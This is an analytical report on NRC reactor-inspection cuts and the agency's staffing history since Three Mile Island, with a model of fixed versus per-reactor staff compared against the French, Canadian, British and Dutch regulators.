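The commission made two changes to King's plan that the 38 percent leaves out. Herrera (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, the memo that sets out the decision, told the staff to keep a team inspection of companies' corrective action programmes, which King had wanted to remove from the regular schedule. The team will be smaller and will visit every three years. The commission also decided that a new 175-hour engineering inspection should take place every three years instead of every year. Obadina and Siwy, in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, calculated that the first change adds 35 hours a year to King's plan and the second removes about 117. The new total is then:

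1,245 + 35 − 117 = 1,163 hours a year

That is a cut of about 42 percent from 2,018, but the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* gives 38 percent. Engineering inspection has the steepest cut, from 280 hours a year to about 58.

The comparison also depends on the starting year. King compared the 2,012 hours with the 2,165 that the NRC required in 2000, which suggests that inspection had hardly changed in 25 years. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* called this somewhat misleading, because the hours had risen to nearly 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. The new total is about half of that peak.

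This is the biggest change in reactor inspection in 25 years, but it makes little difference to the number of staff per reactor. If all 55 sites lost 773 hours a year, the NRC would save about 42,500 hours, which is 29 FTE at 1,481 hours each, or 0.3 per reactor. The whole-agency ratio would fall by about 1 percent, while baseline inspection would fall by more than a third.

### Arguments over the cut

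President Trump had ordered the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens on plants, and the ADVANCE Act required it to look for ways to improve its inspections. King mainly argued that plants had become safer while inspection hours had barely changed. The yearly number of "precursors", faults and events that could have led to a serious accident, had fallen by about 60 percent since 2000. Sudden reactor shutdowns were about half as common as in the first five years of the Reactor Oversight Process, despite a slight recent rise. Since 2015 there had been about 70 percent fewer findings above green each year than between 2000 and 2014, partly because the NRC had changed how it graded security problems.

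Some inspections also seemed to achieve little. In a staff video, Jeremy Groom, acting head of the NRC's reactor office, said the security, radiation and emergency programmes "don't yield a lot of findings" because the companies now manage them well. Nilsen reported his remarks in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has ...*, a CNN article published before the vote.

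The safety record supports some reduction, but it does not show how large it should be. King acknowledged that the NRC could not work out exactly how many hours of inspection it needs to judge a plant's performance. The NRC has 25 years of detailed records on about a hundred similar reactors, and a new regulator of AI companies would have much less evidence.

Plants may also have become safer partly because the NRC inspected them. Crowell voted for most of the plan but warned against weakening a programme that had clearly worked. He also recalled a lesson of Three Mile Island, that the NRC had been so focused on licensing new plants that it paid too little attention to those already running. The commission's decision describes the agency's focus as shifting from oversight back to licensing.

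The commissioners disagreed most about engineering inspections, which look for hidden faults in a plant's design and equipment. Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, argued that the NRC should not judge these inspections by how many serious findings they produce. They check that safety equipment would work in a rare emergency, so a weakness may do no harm for years. Marzano and Crowell wanted the inspection to stay annual until the NRC had reviewed the new version. Weaver, in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, suggested running it for two years before moving to a three-year cycle. Wright, in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, backed the chairman's proposal to hold it every three years, which the commission adopted.

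They agreed more easily on the corrective action team. King had wanted to give its work to the resident inspectors. He noted that in ten years the NRC had made 972 findings under the corrective action procedure, and that only 12 were white, none of them from the team visits. Wright replied that a visiting team gives the NRC a fresh view of the company. Crowell thought the number of white findings was the wrong test, because the team checks whether the company can catch its own problems before they become serious.

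King acknowledged that under his plan, without large team inspections, the NRC might miss some hidden faults and be slower to notice the early signs of a plant getting worse. An NRC employee who spoke to Nilsen did not expect the cut to cause a major accident but thought inspectors would overlook some problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objected to the security changes, which will phase out the mock attacks the NRC runs at plants every three years.

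The commission also raised the threshold for publishing a finding, which could make the effects of the cut harder to measure. A problem now generally counts as more than minor only if it has had an actual effect. For example, a mistake that shuts down the reactor is still a finding, but one that might make the plant less reliable in future is minor. The NRC will therefore publish fewer green findings even if plants have as many problems as before. It plans to review the new programme by December 2028, and the commission has said the staff can adjust inspections again if safety declines significantly.

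### Whether being on site finds problems

In 1979 the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, listed weaknesses in the resident programme. It was concerned about the inspectors' objectivity, the hours they covered and their qualifications.

There is little direct evidence on whether resident inspectors stay objective. The early trial involved only two inspectors, so it could not show much about residents in general. A House committee warned that residents would see more of the company's staff than of their own colleagues. The NRC's independence rules are a sensible precaution, and the agency also had residents keep in frequent contact with their regional supervisors.

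Two inspectors also cannot watch a plant around the clock. Volgenau had argued that a full-time resident could be present for all key events, but the accident at Three Mile Island began at about four in the morning. Residents now do some inspections at night and on weekends. When no inspector is present, the NRC depends on the company to operate the plant safely and report what happens.

The NRC responded to doubts about residents' qualifications by saying that specialists would help them. The 2026 changes weaken that response, because most of the cut falls on the specialists. King expected the residents' own procedures to shrink by only 232 hours a year. He planned for residents to use some of that time to help with engineering, security and emergency inspections, which regional staff had mostly done. Marzano worried that this would overburden the residents, and the commission ordered training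 for the new work.

Greher and colleagues found that resident inspectors spent at least half of their time on inspection in the programme's early days, compared with about a quarter for inspectors based in regional offices. The companies liked having residents at their plants, but would not say that residents made the plants safer.

The Covid-19 pandemic was a rough test of what happens when inspections are disrupted. King attributed a low point in green findings in 2020 to the pandemic's effect on inspections, and the rise between 2021 and 2024 to the recovery. In those years, problems that inspectors had to look for rose more than problems revealed by their effects on equipment or operations, which suggests that some problems stay hidden when inspectors do less. But nearly all the problems found were minor enough to be green, and the NRC had changed how inspectors judged small problems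 before the pandemic, so the figures do not show how many accidents inspectors prevent.

At Davis-Besse, a one-reactor plant in Ohio, a serious problem developed for years despite the resident programme. In 2002 workers discovered that boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction, had leaked with the cooling water and eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. At that spot, only a thin stainless steel lining still held in the high-pressure water.

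NRC policy provided for two resident inspectors at a single-reactor site throughout that time, and the end of the N+1 rule did not change this. The lid is hard to examine closely while the reactor is running, so the best opportunities came when the plant shut down to refuel. Even with an inspector at the plant every day, finding the damage depended on someone looking in the right place during those shutdowns and understanding what the acid could do.

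In 2026, Crowell cited Davis-Besse as evidence that individual companies can still have serious problems in a mature industry. King's plan keeps the inspection that covers boric acid corrosion but reduces its hours, based on surveys and the industry's recent performance.

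## How NRC staffing changed after Three Mile Island and since

The NRC had about 44 staff per operating reactor in the early 1980s and is on course for about 26 in 2026. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident explains some of the early peak. Later changes depended more on how many reactors companies wanted to build and how Congress and the White House regarded the agency.

### The accident and the two inquiries

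Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had two reactors. On 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The operators wrongly thought the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history sponsored by the NRC, describes a severe crisis that grew out of mistakes, oversights and misjudgements. The plant did not release enough radiation to seriously threaten the health of people nearby.

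President Carter appointed John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to lead a commission investigating the accident. The commission criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing at the expense of safety, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026). It also thought that some key offices still shared the old Atomic Energy Commission's enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power. The NRC's own inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reported in January 1980 and blamed the agency's management. Both inquiries recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commissioners but gave the chairman more authority over the staff.

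These were mainly faults of organisation and attention. Before the accident the NRC had concentrated on equipment and paid much less attention to the people who ran it. In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged, but the NRC did not make sure that other plants learned from the event. Hiring more people would not necessarily have helped, because nobody had the job of studying such events across all plants. The NRC set up an office to do this after Three Mile Island.

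The Atomic Energy Commission was short of staff in the 1960s. Longstreth and colleagues found that its licensing and inspection work grew sixfold while its staff grew by only half. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. Utilities could easily see the shortage because it delayed their plants, while the weaknesses that Kemeny criticised were harder to see until an accident happened.

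### Staff per reactor since 1980

| Date | What the staff figure counts | Staff | Operating reactors | Staff per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | Employees in post | 2,800 | about 70 | about 40 |
| Fiscal year 1982 | FTE, actual | 3,468 | about 78 | about 44 |
| Fiscal year 1985 | FTE, as planned in January 1983 | 3,325 | about 95 | about 35 |
| Fiscal year 2005 | FTE, enacted | 3,061 | 104 | 29.4 |
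| Fiscal year 2011 | FTE, enacted | 3,931 | 104 | 37.8 |
| Fiscal year 2025 | FTE, actual | 2,809 | 95 | 29.6 |
| Fiscal year 2026 | FTE, enacted | 2,802 | 95 | 29.5 |
| Fiscal year 2026 | FTE, projected use | 2,453 | 95 | 25.8 |

The 1980 figure is a headcount, while the 1982 figure is in FTE and includes part-time and temporary staff. The NRC therefore probably grew by less than the 668 shown in the table between those years. The reactor counts for the 1980s are approximate because some licensed reactors were not running. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, for example, did not restart until 1985.

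Between 1982 and 1985, the number of NRC staff per operating reactor fell from 44 to 35, mostly because new plants opened. The NRC planned to reduce its staff by only 4 percent, while the number of operating reactors rose by about a fifth. Many of the staff in 1982 were working on those new plants, which did not yet count as operating reactors. The peak of 44 therefore overstates how much attention each operating reactor received. Today's whole-agency ratio also overstates this because it includes staff who review new designs.

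The NRC had almost the same number of staff per reactor in 2005 and 2025, but in between it grew by 870 FTE and then shrank by more than that. Its enacted budgets averaged 3,207 FTE over its first 40 years, according to a budget history it prepared for Project Aim, its plan to cut costs. The enacted 2026 budget is about 400 FTE below that average.

### Why the NRC grew after 1979

The recommendations that followed the accident gave the NRC new kinds of work. It recruited for nearly a year to staff a human factors group, which studied how operators deal with controls, alarms and procedures. It planned yearly examinations for reactor operators and design guidelines for control rooms. It also had to evaluate the emergency plans of companies, states and local governments. The NRC's *Transition Briefing Book* (1980), written for the incoming Reagan administration, listed a human factors division,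 an emergency preparedness unit and an office for the Three Mile Island programme.

The NRC also needed staff for reactors that companies had started building before the accident. Utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, and the NRC issued no new operating licences until February 1980, but many plants were still unfinished. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor received its operating licence in 1976, six years after its construction permit, while the second took 13 years, from 1974 to 1987. NRC staff had to review and inspect plants like this for years after new orders had stopped.

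Some of the growth in inspection would have happened without the accident, because the commissioners had approved resident inspectors in 1977. The NRC hired 146 inspectors after Three Mile Island and, because of the accident, decided to post a second resident at most sites. But Volgenau had estimated before the accident that an inspection programme with full-time residents would need 1,147 people in 1981. The inspection office used 959 FTE in 1982, according to the NRC's January 1983 budget. The comparison is rough, because his estimate may have assumed more reactors than companies went on to build, but it suggests that the accident sped up a change that was already under way.

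Nobody can divide the growth exactly among these causes because they overlap. An engineer reviewing an unfinished plant in 1981, for example, might have spent much of the time checking it against requirements that the accident had prompted.

### Hiring freezes in 1980 and 1981

The accident response had already taken inspectors away from the resident programme when, in March 1980, President Carter limited federal agencies to one new employee for every two who left. Ahearne (1980), then the NRC's chairman, asked the White House budget office to exempt the agency. Congress had approved a ceiling of 3,034 staff and was considering an additional budget that would raise it to 3,094. Ahearne expected the NRC to have only 2,894 by the end of September, 200 below the higher figure.

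The limit was especially hard on the NRC because it applied from 29 February, two weeks before Carter announced it. In those two weeks the agency offered jobs to about 125 people. Two employees had to leave for each of those offers before the NRC could make any more, and only about 24 were leaving each month. Ahearne warned that the NRC could not make another offer until after the fiscal year ended in September. He did not think reassigning staff would help, because the agency had too few people with the right skills.

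Carter's administration later exempted inspectors and some other posts from the limit. Soon afterwards President Reagan imposed a freeze of his own. In February 1981 the NRC (1981) told Congress that it had 213 vacancies and might have 453 by the end of the fiscal year. It could no longer honour 292 job offers, including 149 that people had accepted. About seven inspectors were resigning each month. If that continued, a quarter of the inspector posts would be empty by the end of September and the NRC would miss 15 to 20 percent of its planned inspections for the year.

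The NRC faced obstacles to hiring besides money. One in five candidates turned it down, and private companies could offer better pay to the few people with nuclear training. Many of those who accepted had to wait for a security review before they could start. The NRC used 3,468 FTE in 1982, so it seems to have eventually filled most of the gap, but for two years after the accident its approved staffing was a poor measure of how many people it had.

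The White House also wanted faster licensing. In March 1981 Reagan replaced Ahearne as chairman with Joseph Hendrie, who had held the post at the time of the accident. Many people took this as a reaction to slow licensing under Ahearne, according to *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026).

### Cuts and complaints in the 1980s and 1990s

By January 1983 the NRC was already planning to shrink. It planned to cut headquarters staff from 2,686 FTE in 1982 to 2,308 in 1985, while increasing regional staff from 782 to 1,017. The regional offices were taking over work such as licensing reactor operators and approving some changes to plants. Over the same period, inspection would gain 31 FTE, research would lose 31, and central management and administration would lose 70.

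The NRC became much stricter without a matching increase in staff. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. In a 1981 survey, plant operators complained that its constant new orders and reporting requirements distracted them from running plants safely. In 1994 several utilities commissioned a study from the consulting firm Towers Perrin, which concluded that inspectors often asked for things the rules did not require. Of the plant employees it surveyed, 41 percent reported that the NRC had retaliated when they refused its requests.

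In 1997, Congress's auditors raised the opposite concern, faulting the NRC for tolerating worsening performance at some plants and not making the companies fix known problems. Both complaints could be true, because an agency can be fussy about paperwork at one plant and miss a serious decline at another. Changing the number of staff would not have resolved either complaint, because both were about what inspectors paid attention to.

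The NRC's 1998 budget was the smallest in its 23-year history, adjusted for inflation, according to Shirley Jackson, its chairman at the time. Research funding had fallen by about 80 percent in 17 years, and the agency had cut its senior executive posts from 220 to 185 since 1994. That summer Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the budget by another third unless the NRC based its oversight on risk and results. Jackson replied that the NRC was already developing such an approach. The agency tested a new system at eight reactors and introduced it in 2000 as the Reactor Oversight Process.

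American reactors ran just over 60 percent of the time in the 1980s, compared with 74 percent in Germany, but had begun to exceed 90 percent by 2000. More reliable plants are not necessarily safer, but they give inspectors fewer problems to investigate.

The NRC grew somewhat after the attacks of 11 September 2001, for reasons unrelated to the number of reactors or how well they ran. Congress gave the agency an extra $36 million for 2002, and the agency ordered all 104 plants to strengthen their security. It opened a separate security and emergency office in April 2002. In 2005 Congress required it to evaluate security at each plant at least every three years, partly through mock attacks.

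### The growth for new reactors, 2005 to 2011

In the early 2000s, rising demand for electricity and worries about oil and gas supplies revived interest in nuclear power. Congress offered loan guarantees and tax incentives for new reactors, and the NRC prepared for 20 applications to build 29 reactors. The agency's budget history gives the main reasons for each increase in staff.

| Fiscal year | FTE added | Main reasons |
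|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 175 | Reactor licensing and inspection |
| 2007 and 2008 | 430 | New reactors |
| 2009 | 142 | Licence renewals, safety inspections, fire protection and uranium enrichment plants |
| 2010 | 113 | New reactor applications, enforcement and tracking of radioactive material |
| 2011 | 10 | Remainder of the increase |
| Total | 870 | |

Nearly half of the growth came in 2007 and 2008. If all 430 FTE had worked on new reactors, the NRC would have added about 15 FTE for each reactor it expected to review. Longstreth and colleagues put the peak at more than 4,000 staff, slightly above the 3,931 FTE in the enacted 2011 budget, perhaps because they counted employees rather than FTE.

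By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors, so the NRC's forecast of its licensing work was very close. But utilities never built most of them. The recession reduced demand for electricity, shale gas made gas-fired power cheap, and the March 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan renewed public fears. Utilities started building four reactors, and only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, have begun to operate.

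The NRC had good reason to hire early, because new staff need time to learn the work and a shortage would have caused the kind of delays that utilities had complained about in the 1960s. But the forecast was wrong, and the agency was left with more staff than the existing plants needed. The Fukushima accident hid this surplus for a few years, because the NRC used many of its people to review and order safety improvements at American plants.

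### Project Aim and the cuts that followed

The NRC began Project Aim in 2014, after it had accepted that most of the new reactors it had expected would not be built. The project team proposed a target of about 3,400 FTE and $900 million for 2020, roughly 10 percent below the agency's size at the time. The team expected the NRC to finish its post-Fukushima work and clear its backlog of licensing reviews.

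The team did not think the NRC could return to its 2005 level of 3,061 FTE, because security and international work had grown, computer systems and buildings cost more, and Congress had given all federal agencies more administrative duties. Overheads had risen from 27 percent of the NRC's budget in 2005 to 37 percent in 2014. Part of that increase came from accounting. The NRC moved all its supervisors into the overhead category in 2011 and later moved many back.

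The agency eventually shrank far more than the team had proposed. Congress funded 2,921 FTE for 2025, 479 below the 2020 target and 1,010 below the enacted level for 2011. From 2011 to 2025, the number of operating reactors fell from 104 to 95. At the 2011 ratio of staff to reactors, nine fewer reactors would account for a loss of about 340 FTE, so most of the decline must have had other causes. The NRC also had far fewer new reactors to review and had been trying to work more efficiently.

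### Executive Order 14300 and the departures of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reforming the NRC. The order accused the agency of "throttling nuclear power development" by trying to protect Americans from very remote risks. It set deadlines for licensing decisions and told the NRC to propose new regulations within nine months and finish them within 18. It also called for a reorganisation with job cuts outside reactor licensing.

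Three weeks later Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, the first time a president had removed a sitting NRC commissioner. Another commissioner resigned in July, and for several months the NRC had only three members, the minimum it needed to make decisions. The executive director, the general counsel and many of the most senior technical experts also left, according to Geiger. The commission returned to five members in December.

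In May 2026 Commissioner Crowell told senators that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, a net loss of 451 (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*, 2026). Most of the losses GAO counted were voluntary retirements, so the NRC had limited control over which skills it lost, although the executive order was intended to spare reactor licensing.

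The losses slowed in the spring of 2026. In the first half of the fiscal year, 289 people left and 17 joined, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's status report for January to March. Its next report implies that 68 left and 55 joined between April and June. But these counts include temporary employees, and the NRC expected about 50 summer interns to start at the end of May, so interns may account for most of the apparent recovery in hiring.

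In March the NRC projected that it would use 2,282 FTE over the whole of 2026. In June it raised the projection to 2,453, although more people had left than joined since March. The government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 may have made the March projection too low. The two projections equal 24 to 26 FTE per reactor.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was slow to use new hiring powers in the ADVANCE Act. The Government Accountability Office found that by July 2026 the NRC had used neither its power to hire some people directly nor its power to pay them more. It had used a third power, to pay bonuses, for only 18 employees, who received $335,000 in total. In 2025 the NRC told Congress that it had made 27 direct hires since October 2024, presumably under other laws.

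NRC officials told GAO that one reason for the delay was the reorganisation, which the agency completed in June 2026. The reorganisation removed some layers of management and combined administrative jobs. Officials also wanted to finish a planning tool that would show which skills the NRC lacked, but they had postponed it several times and now expect it by the end of 2026. The agency was therefore deciding on its new structure and staffing without a full inventory of the skills its remaining staff had.

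### Arguments for and against a smaller NRC

Supporters of the changes argue that the NRC can protect the public with fewer people if it stops doing work that makes little difference to safety. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman since January 2026, told senators he wanted the agency to "do less with less". He recalled an earlier review in which staff spent time on a ventilation system that could not have affected the reactor's safety. Commissioner Weaver said the NRC was changing how it reviewed applications, not simply asking fewer people to do the same work faster.

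The NRC approved construction of an advanced reactor for the company TerraPower in under 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule. It renewed the licence of the Robinson plant in South Carolina in less than a year, its fastest renewal so far. Nieh attributed savings of about 30 FTE in licensing and 40 in oversight to efficiencies under the ADVANCE Act. These savings make up just over a third of the 196 FTE that the 2027 budget request would cut. He said the agency was also reducing its support staff.

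Crowell agreed that licensing had become faster, but said the NRC had been reviewing advanced reactors more or less one at a time. He expected it to struggle when several companies with different technologies applied at once. The NRC predicted in 2024 that it would receive 25 applications for small and advanced reactors by 2029. Crowell also worried that the agency might not have enough people to oversee the existing plants.

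Marzano, who used to operate a reactor, warned that people make more mistakes when they have to rush complicated work. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse partly credited the NRC's experienced staff for its recent successes and called the rate of departures unsustainable. He also objected to a cut of nearly a quarter in the budget of the NRC's inspector general, who would normally investigate if political pressure affected a safety decision.

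The fast reviews are good evidence that the NRC used to spend more time than it needed on some applications. They are weaker evidence that it can manage with its present staff, since people who have since left may have worked on those reviews, and they do not show how well it oversees existing plants. Even Weaver told the senators that the NRC needed to hire and was looking for about 80 people. Longstreth and colleagues, who support faster licensing, recommended narrow changes and enough staff in key offices, because large reorganisations can take years to work well.

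### Hazard, workload and politics

New evidence about hazards explains some of the changes since 1979, including the human factors work, the second resident inspectors and the security programme that followed the 2001 attacks. The Fukushima accident also created a lot of work for the NRC, but the agency was already at its largest, so the accident probably delayed cuts more than it added staff.

Expected workload explains the largest changes in staffing. The NRC grew by 870 FTE, or 28 percent, between 2005 and 2011, mainly because companies planned to build reactors, not because operating plants had become that much more dangerous. Project Aim began because companies had dropped those plans. Reactors under construction had similarly kept the staff-per-reactor ratio high in the early 1980s.

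Politics affected NRC staffing most during the hiring freezes of 1980 and 1981 and again from 2025. In 1980 and 1981, presidents restricted hiring across the government just after Three Mile Island had given the NRC more to do. From 2025, the agency lost staff while it was rewriting its regulations and expecting more applications, so workload cannot explain the fall. Better safety and more efficient reviews may justify part of it, but many people left before the NRC had worked out how many it needed. Domenici's threat in 1998 mainly changed how the NRC inspected plants rather than how many people it employed.

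These causes make the ratio an unreliable measure of how much oversight a reactor needs. A benchmark based on the NRC would have been 29 staff per reactor in 2005 and 38 in 2011, although the number of operating reactors was the same.

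## Why regulators of small reactor fleets have more staff per reactor

The Dutch nuclear regulator has about 206 full-time staff and one operating power reactor to oversee. At the NRC's ratio of 18.4 FTE per operating reactor, it would have 18. Those 18 people would have to cover reactor physics, metal fatigue, fire, security, emergency planning and nuclear law, and take turns being on call at night.

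Inspection work mostly shrinks with the number of reactors, but a fire protection rule takes about as long to write for five reactors as for 95. Multiplying the NRC's average staff per reactor by a smaller number of reactors therefore underestimates the staff a regulator needs.

### Fixed and per-facility staff

In a simple model, a regulator has two groups of staff. It needs fixed staff, such as rule writers and lawyers, however many facilities it oversees. The number of per-facility staff, such as resident inspectors, grows with the number of facilities.

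total staff = fixed staff + (per-facility staff × number of facilities)

Dividing both sides by the number of facilities gives the average:

staff per facility = per-facility staff + (fixed staff ÷ number of facilities)

A regulator needs some staff, such as rule writers and lawyers, however many reactors it oversees. In a large fleet, these fixed staff are divided among many reactors, so the average staff per reactor is close to the number needed for each reactor's own oversight. In a small fleet, fixed staff can be most of the average. The average also overstates the staff needed for one more reactor, because the regulator already has its fixed staff.

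Licence applications don't fit the model well. They depend on what companies want to build or change, and a country with few reactors may have many plans for new ones.

### Sorting the NRC's work

Rule writing and legal advice are the easiest work to classify as fixed. Emergency response is nearly as clear, because a regulator needs enough trained people that someone is always available. The Dutch regulator, the Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection (ANVS), wants at least four people in each staff group that fills a role in a radiation emergency, according to its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). In 2025 its group of nuclear advisers had only just enough people, because one was still in training. A second Dutch power reactor would not double that minimum.

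Resident and baseline inspections are the clearest examples of work that regulators must do for each facility, although the NRC sets its minimum of two resident inspectors per site, not per reactor. Plants with problems also take more of a regulator's time. In 2025/26, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) put the Hartlepool plant under its highest level of attention to get the operator to make improvements.

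Licensing is harder to classify. The number of routine licence changes roughly follows the number of reactors, so this can reasonably be treated as per-facility work. But the NRC needs specialists in every field an application might raise, even if some would have little to do in a small fleet, which suggests that much of the licensing staff is fixed. The work of reviewing new designs depends on the number of applications, so the NRC's New Reactors programme would need its 317 FTE for the same applications whether 95 reactors were running or five.

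How much research a regulator needs depends partly on how many reactor designs its country has. France reviews the safety of its reactors every ten years, starting with a generic phase for each type. In April 2025 the French regulator's expert group gave its opinion on the generic phase for the 20 French reactors of 1,300 megawatts. Five reactors of five different designs could therefore need more research and analysis than 20 identical ones.

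Training and central support are partly fixed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) training centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee, would still need instructors for each subject if it had fewer inspectors to teach, but it could run fewer classes. The NRC's 2027 budget request has 12 percent fewer programme staff and 8 percent fewer central support staff than its enacted 2025 budget. If central support always shrank two-thirds as fast as programme staff, about a third of it would be fixed. Two years of cuts are weak evidence, though, especially because the agency was also trying to reduce its overheads.

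### A worked example for 95, 20 and 5 reactors

The example starts with the 1,747 FTE that the enacted 2026 budget provides for operating reactors, including central support. It leaves out new reactors and assumes that each reactor in a smaller fleet would need as much inspection and as many licence changes as an American reactor does now. The number of supervisors scales with the number of staff they supervise. Policy support, such as legal advice, stays the same size however many reactors there are, and the rest of central support scales with the number of other staff.

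In the middle case, oversight and licensing are per-facility work. Rule writing, research, training, event response and a few smaller groups are fixed. That gives 482 fixed staff and 13.3 more for each reactor, so a fleet of 20 would need:

482 + (13.3 × 20) = 748 staff, or 37.4 per reactor

The other two cases sort the work differently to test how much the sorting affects the result. In the low case, only rule writing and policy support count as fixed, along with the supervisors and support staff that rule writers need. In the high case, everything counts as fixed except oversight and the staff who support it.

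| Case | Fixed staff | Added per reactor | Staff per reactor, 95 reactors | Staff per reactor, 20 reactors | Staff per reactor, 5 reactors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 129 | 17.0 | 18.4 | 23.5 | 43 |
| Middle | 482 | 13.3 | 18.4 | 37.4 | 110 |
| High | 989 | 8.0 | 18.4 | 57.4 | 206 |

All three cases match the NRC's present staffing exactly, so a single year of its budget is not enough to tell which is right. For five reactors, they give totals ranging from about 210 staff to about 1,030. Anyone who applies the NRC's ratio to a handful of facilities is assuming which jobs are fixed, even if they do not say so.

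### Regulators in four other countries

Other countries' fleets range from one reactor to 57, so we can use them to test the model. The British staffing figure comes from ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). The French figure comes from *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection* (2026), a chapter of the annual report by the Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR). *Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's 2024–25 Annual Report* gives the number of staff at the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC).

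| Country and regulator | Date and type of figure | Staff | Power reactors | Staff per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, NRC | Fiscal year 2025, actual FTE | 2,809 | 95 | 29.6 |
| France, ASNR | End of 2025, employees | 2,126 | 57 | 37.3 |
| Canada, CNSC | 2024–25, actual FTE | 1,015 | 17 | 59.7 |
| Britain, ONR | 2025/26, average FTE | 658 | 9 | 73.1 |
| Netherlands, ANVS | End of 2025, FTE | 206 | 1 | 206 |

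Staff per reactor rises with each step down in fleet size, as the model predicts. The French figure counts employees rather than full-time equivalents (FTE), but using ASNR's budget ceiling of 2,025 FTE would lower it only to 35.5 per reactor.

The model fits the sizes of the staffing differences less well. If it were exactly right and the regulators did the same work, each additional reactor would add the same number of staff. Instead, each additional reactor adds 57 staff between the Netherlands and Britain, 45 between Britain and Canada, 28 between Canada and France, and 18 between France and the United States. A British reactor is unlikely to need three times as many regulators as an American one, so much of the difference must come from the regulators' other duties.

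### Work on things other than operating reactors

Britain's ONR is an example of how much work those other duties can involve. It charges the industry the full cost of most of its work, so its income is a rough guide to how its staff spend their time. Of the £99.5 million it received in fees and charges in 2025/26, £18.1 million came from assessing new reactor designs, £14.2 million from civil nuclear security, and £7.1 million from safeguards, which check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons.

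Another £58.0 million came from regulating licensed sites. These include the nine operating reactors, but also Sellafield, where companies store old waste and plutonium, and Devonport Royal Dockyard, which maintains nuclear submarines. The NRC doesn't regulate naval reactors or the shipyards that service them.

ONR does not publish how much it spends on operating reactors, but the amount can be estimated from its accounts. EDF runs all nine operating reactors. ONR doesn't name its customers, but the two largest paid £33.5 million and £22.4 million. If ONR bills EDF's stations as one customer, EDF paid at most £33.5 million, or 34 percent of ONR's income from charges. The same share of ONR's staff would be about 221 FTE, or 25 per reactor. If EDF was the second-largest customer, its share would be about 148 FTE, or 16 per reactor. Some of that work was on stations that EDF had already closed.

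The corrected British ratio of 16 to 25 staff per reactor is close to the NRC's 18.4 and far below the original 73, so most of Britain's apparently generous staffing has little to do with its small fleet. ONR may still have many fixed staff, such as lawyers and managers, but its charges spread their cost over Sellafield, the dockyards and everything else it regulates. If ONR regulated only the nine reactors, the whole cost would be charged to them.

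Canada's figures are harder to correct because the CNSC reports most of its work as a single programme. The CNSC licenses medical and industrial uses of radioactive material across the country, work that the NRC shares with the states. *The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's 2025-26 Departmental Plan* mentions, for example, a licence renewal for Nordion, which makes radiation sources for cancer therapy.

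Staffing at Canada's regulator, the CNSC, shows some sign of fixed overheads. In 2023–24 it used 968 FTE, of which 644 worked in nuclear regulation. The remaining third were in internal services, compared with about a fifth of the NRC's staff in corporate support. Fixed overheads would be expected to take up a larger share of a smaller regulator's staff, although the two agencies may classify support staff differently.

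Canada had two fewer operating reactors by the end of 2024, after Ontario Power Generation closed two units at its Pickering plant. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) added 47 staff over the same period, so its staff per reactor rose from 51 to 60. Closed reactors still need oversight, and the commission was preparing for new ones. CNSC plans to have 1,100 full-time equivalent staff in 2026–27.

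New projects have had a similar effect in the Netherlands. The Dutch regulator, ANVS, grew by 29.7 FTE in 2025, or 17 percent, although the country still had only one power reactor, Borssele. The government wants new nuclear plants, and Borssele's owner wants to keep it running after 2033. ANVS was also inspecting the construction of PALLAS, a reactor that will make medical isotopes. It oversees research reactors and the use of radiation in hospitals and industry too, so its 206 staff do much more than regulate one power reactor.

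The French total is too low in one respect, because it leaves out the staff who regulate security at nuclear plants, who work in a separate office in the environment ministry. The NRC's total includes that work. But ASNR's staff also review fuel plants, a planned deep repository for radioactive waste and the design of the next French reactors.

### Technical institutes outside the regulator

Until the end of 2024, France's nuclear regulator relied on a separate public institute, IRSN, for much of its technical analysis. The two merged in January 2025 to form ASNR, which combined about 500 officials from the regulator with 1,600 institute employees, according to a record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale. The merger raised France's regulatory staff per reactor from about nine to 37, although the same people were doing much the same work.

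Neither figure is directly comparable to the NRC's. The figure of nine leaves out the engineers who check the company's safety case, and NRC staff do a lot of that work themselves. The figure of 37 includes people who monitor radioactivity in the environment and study the health effects of radiation, which are much smaller parts of the NRC's work. The most comparable figure is somewhere between the two, so France could have more or fewer staff per reactor than the United States.

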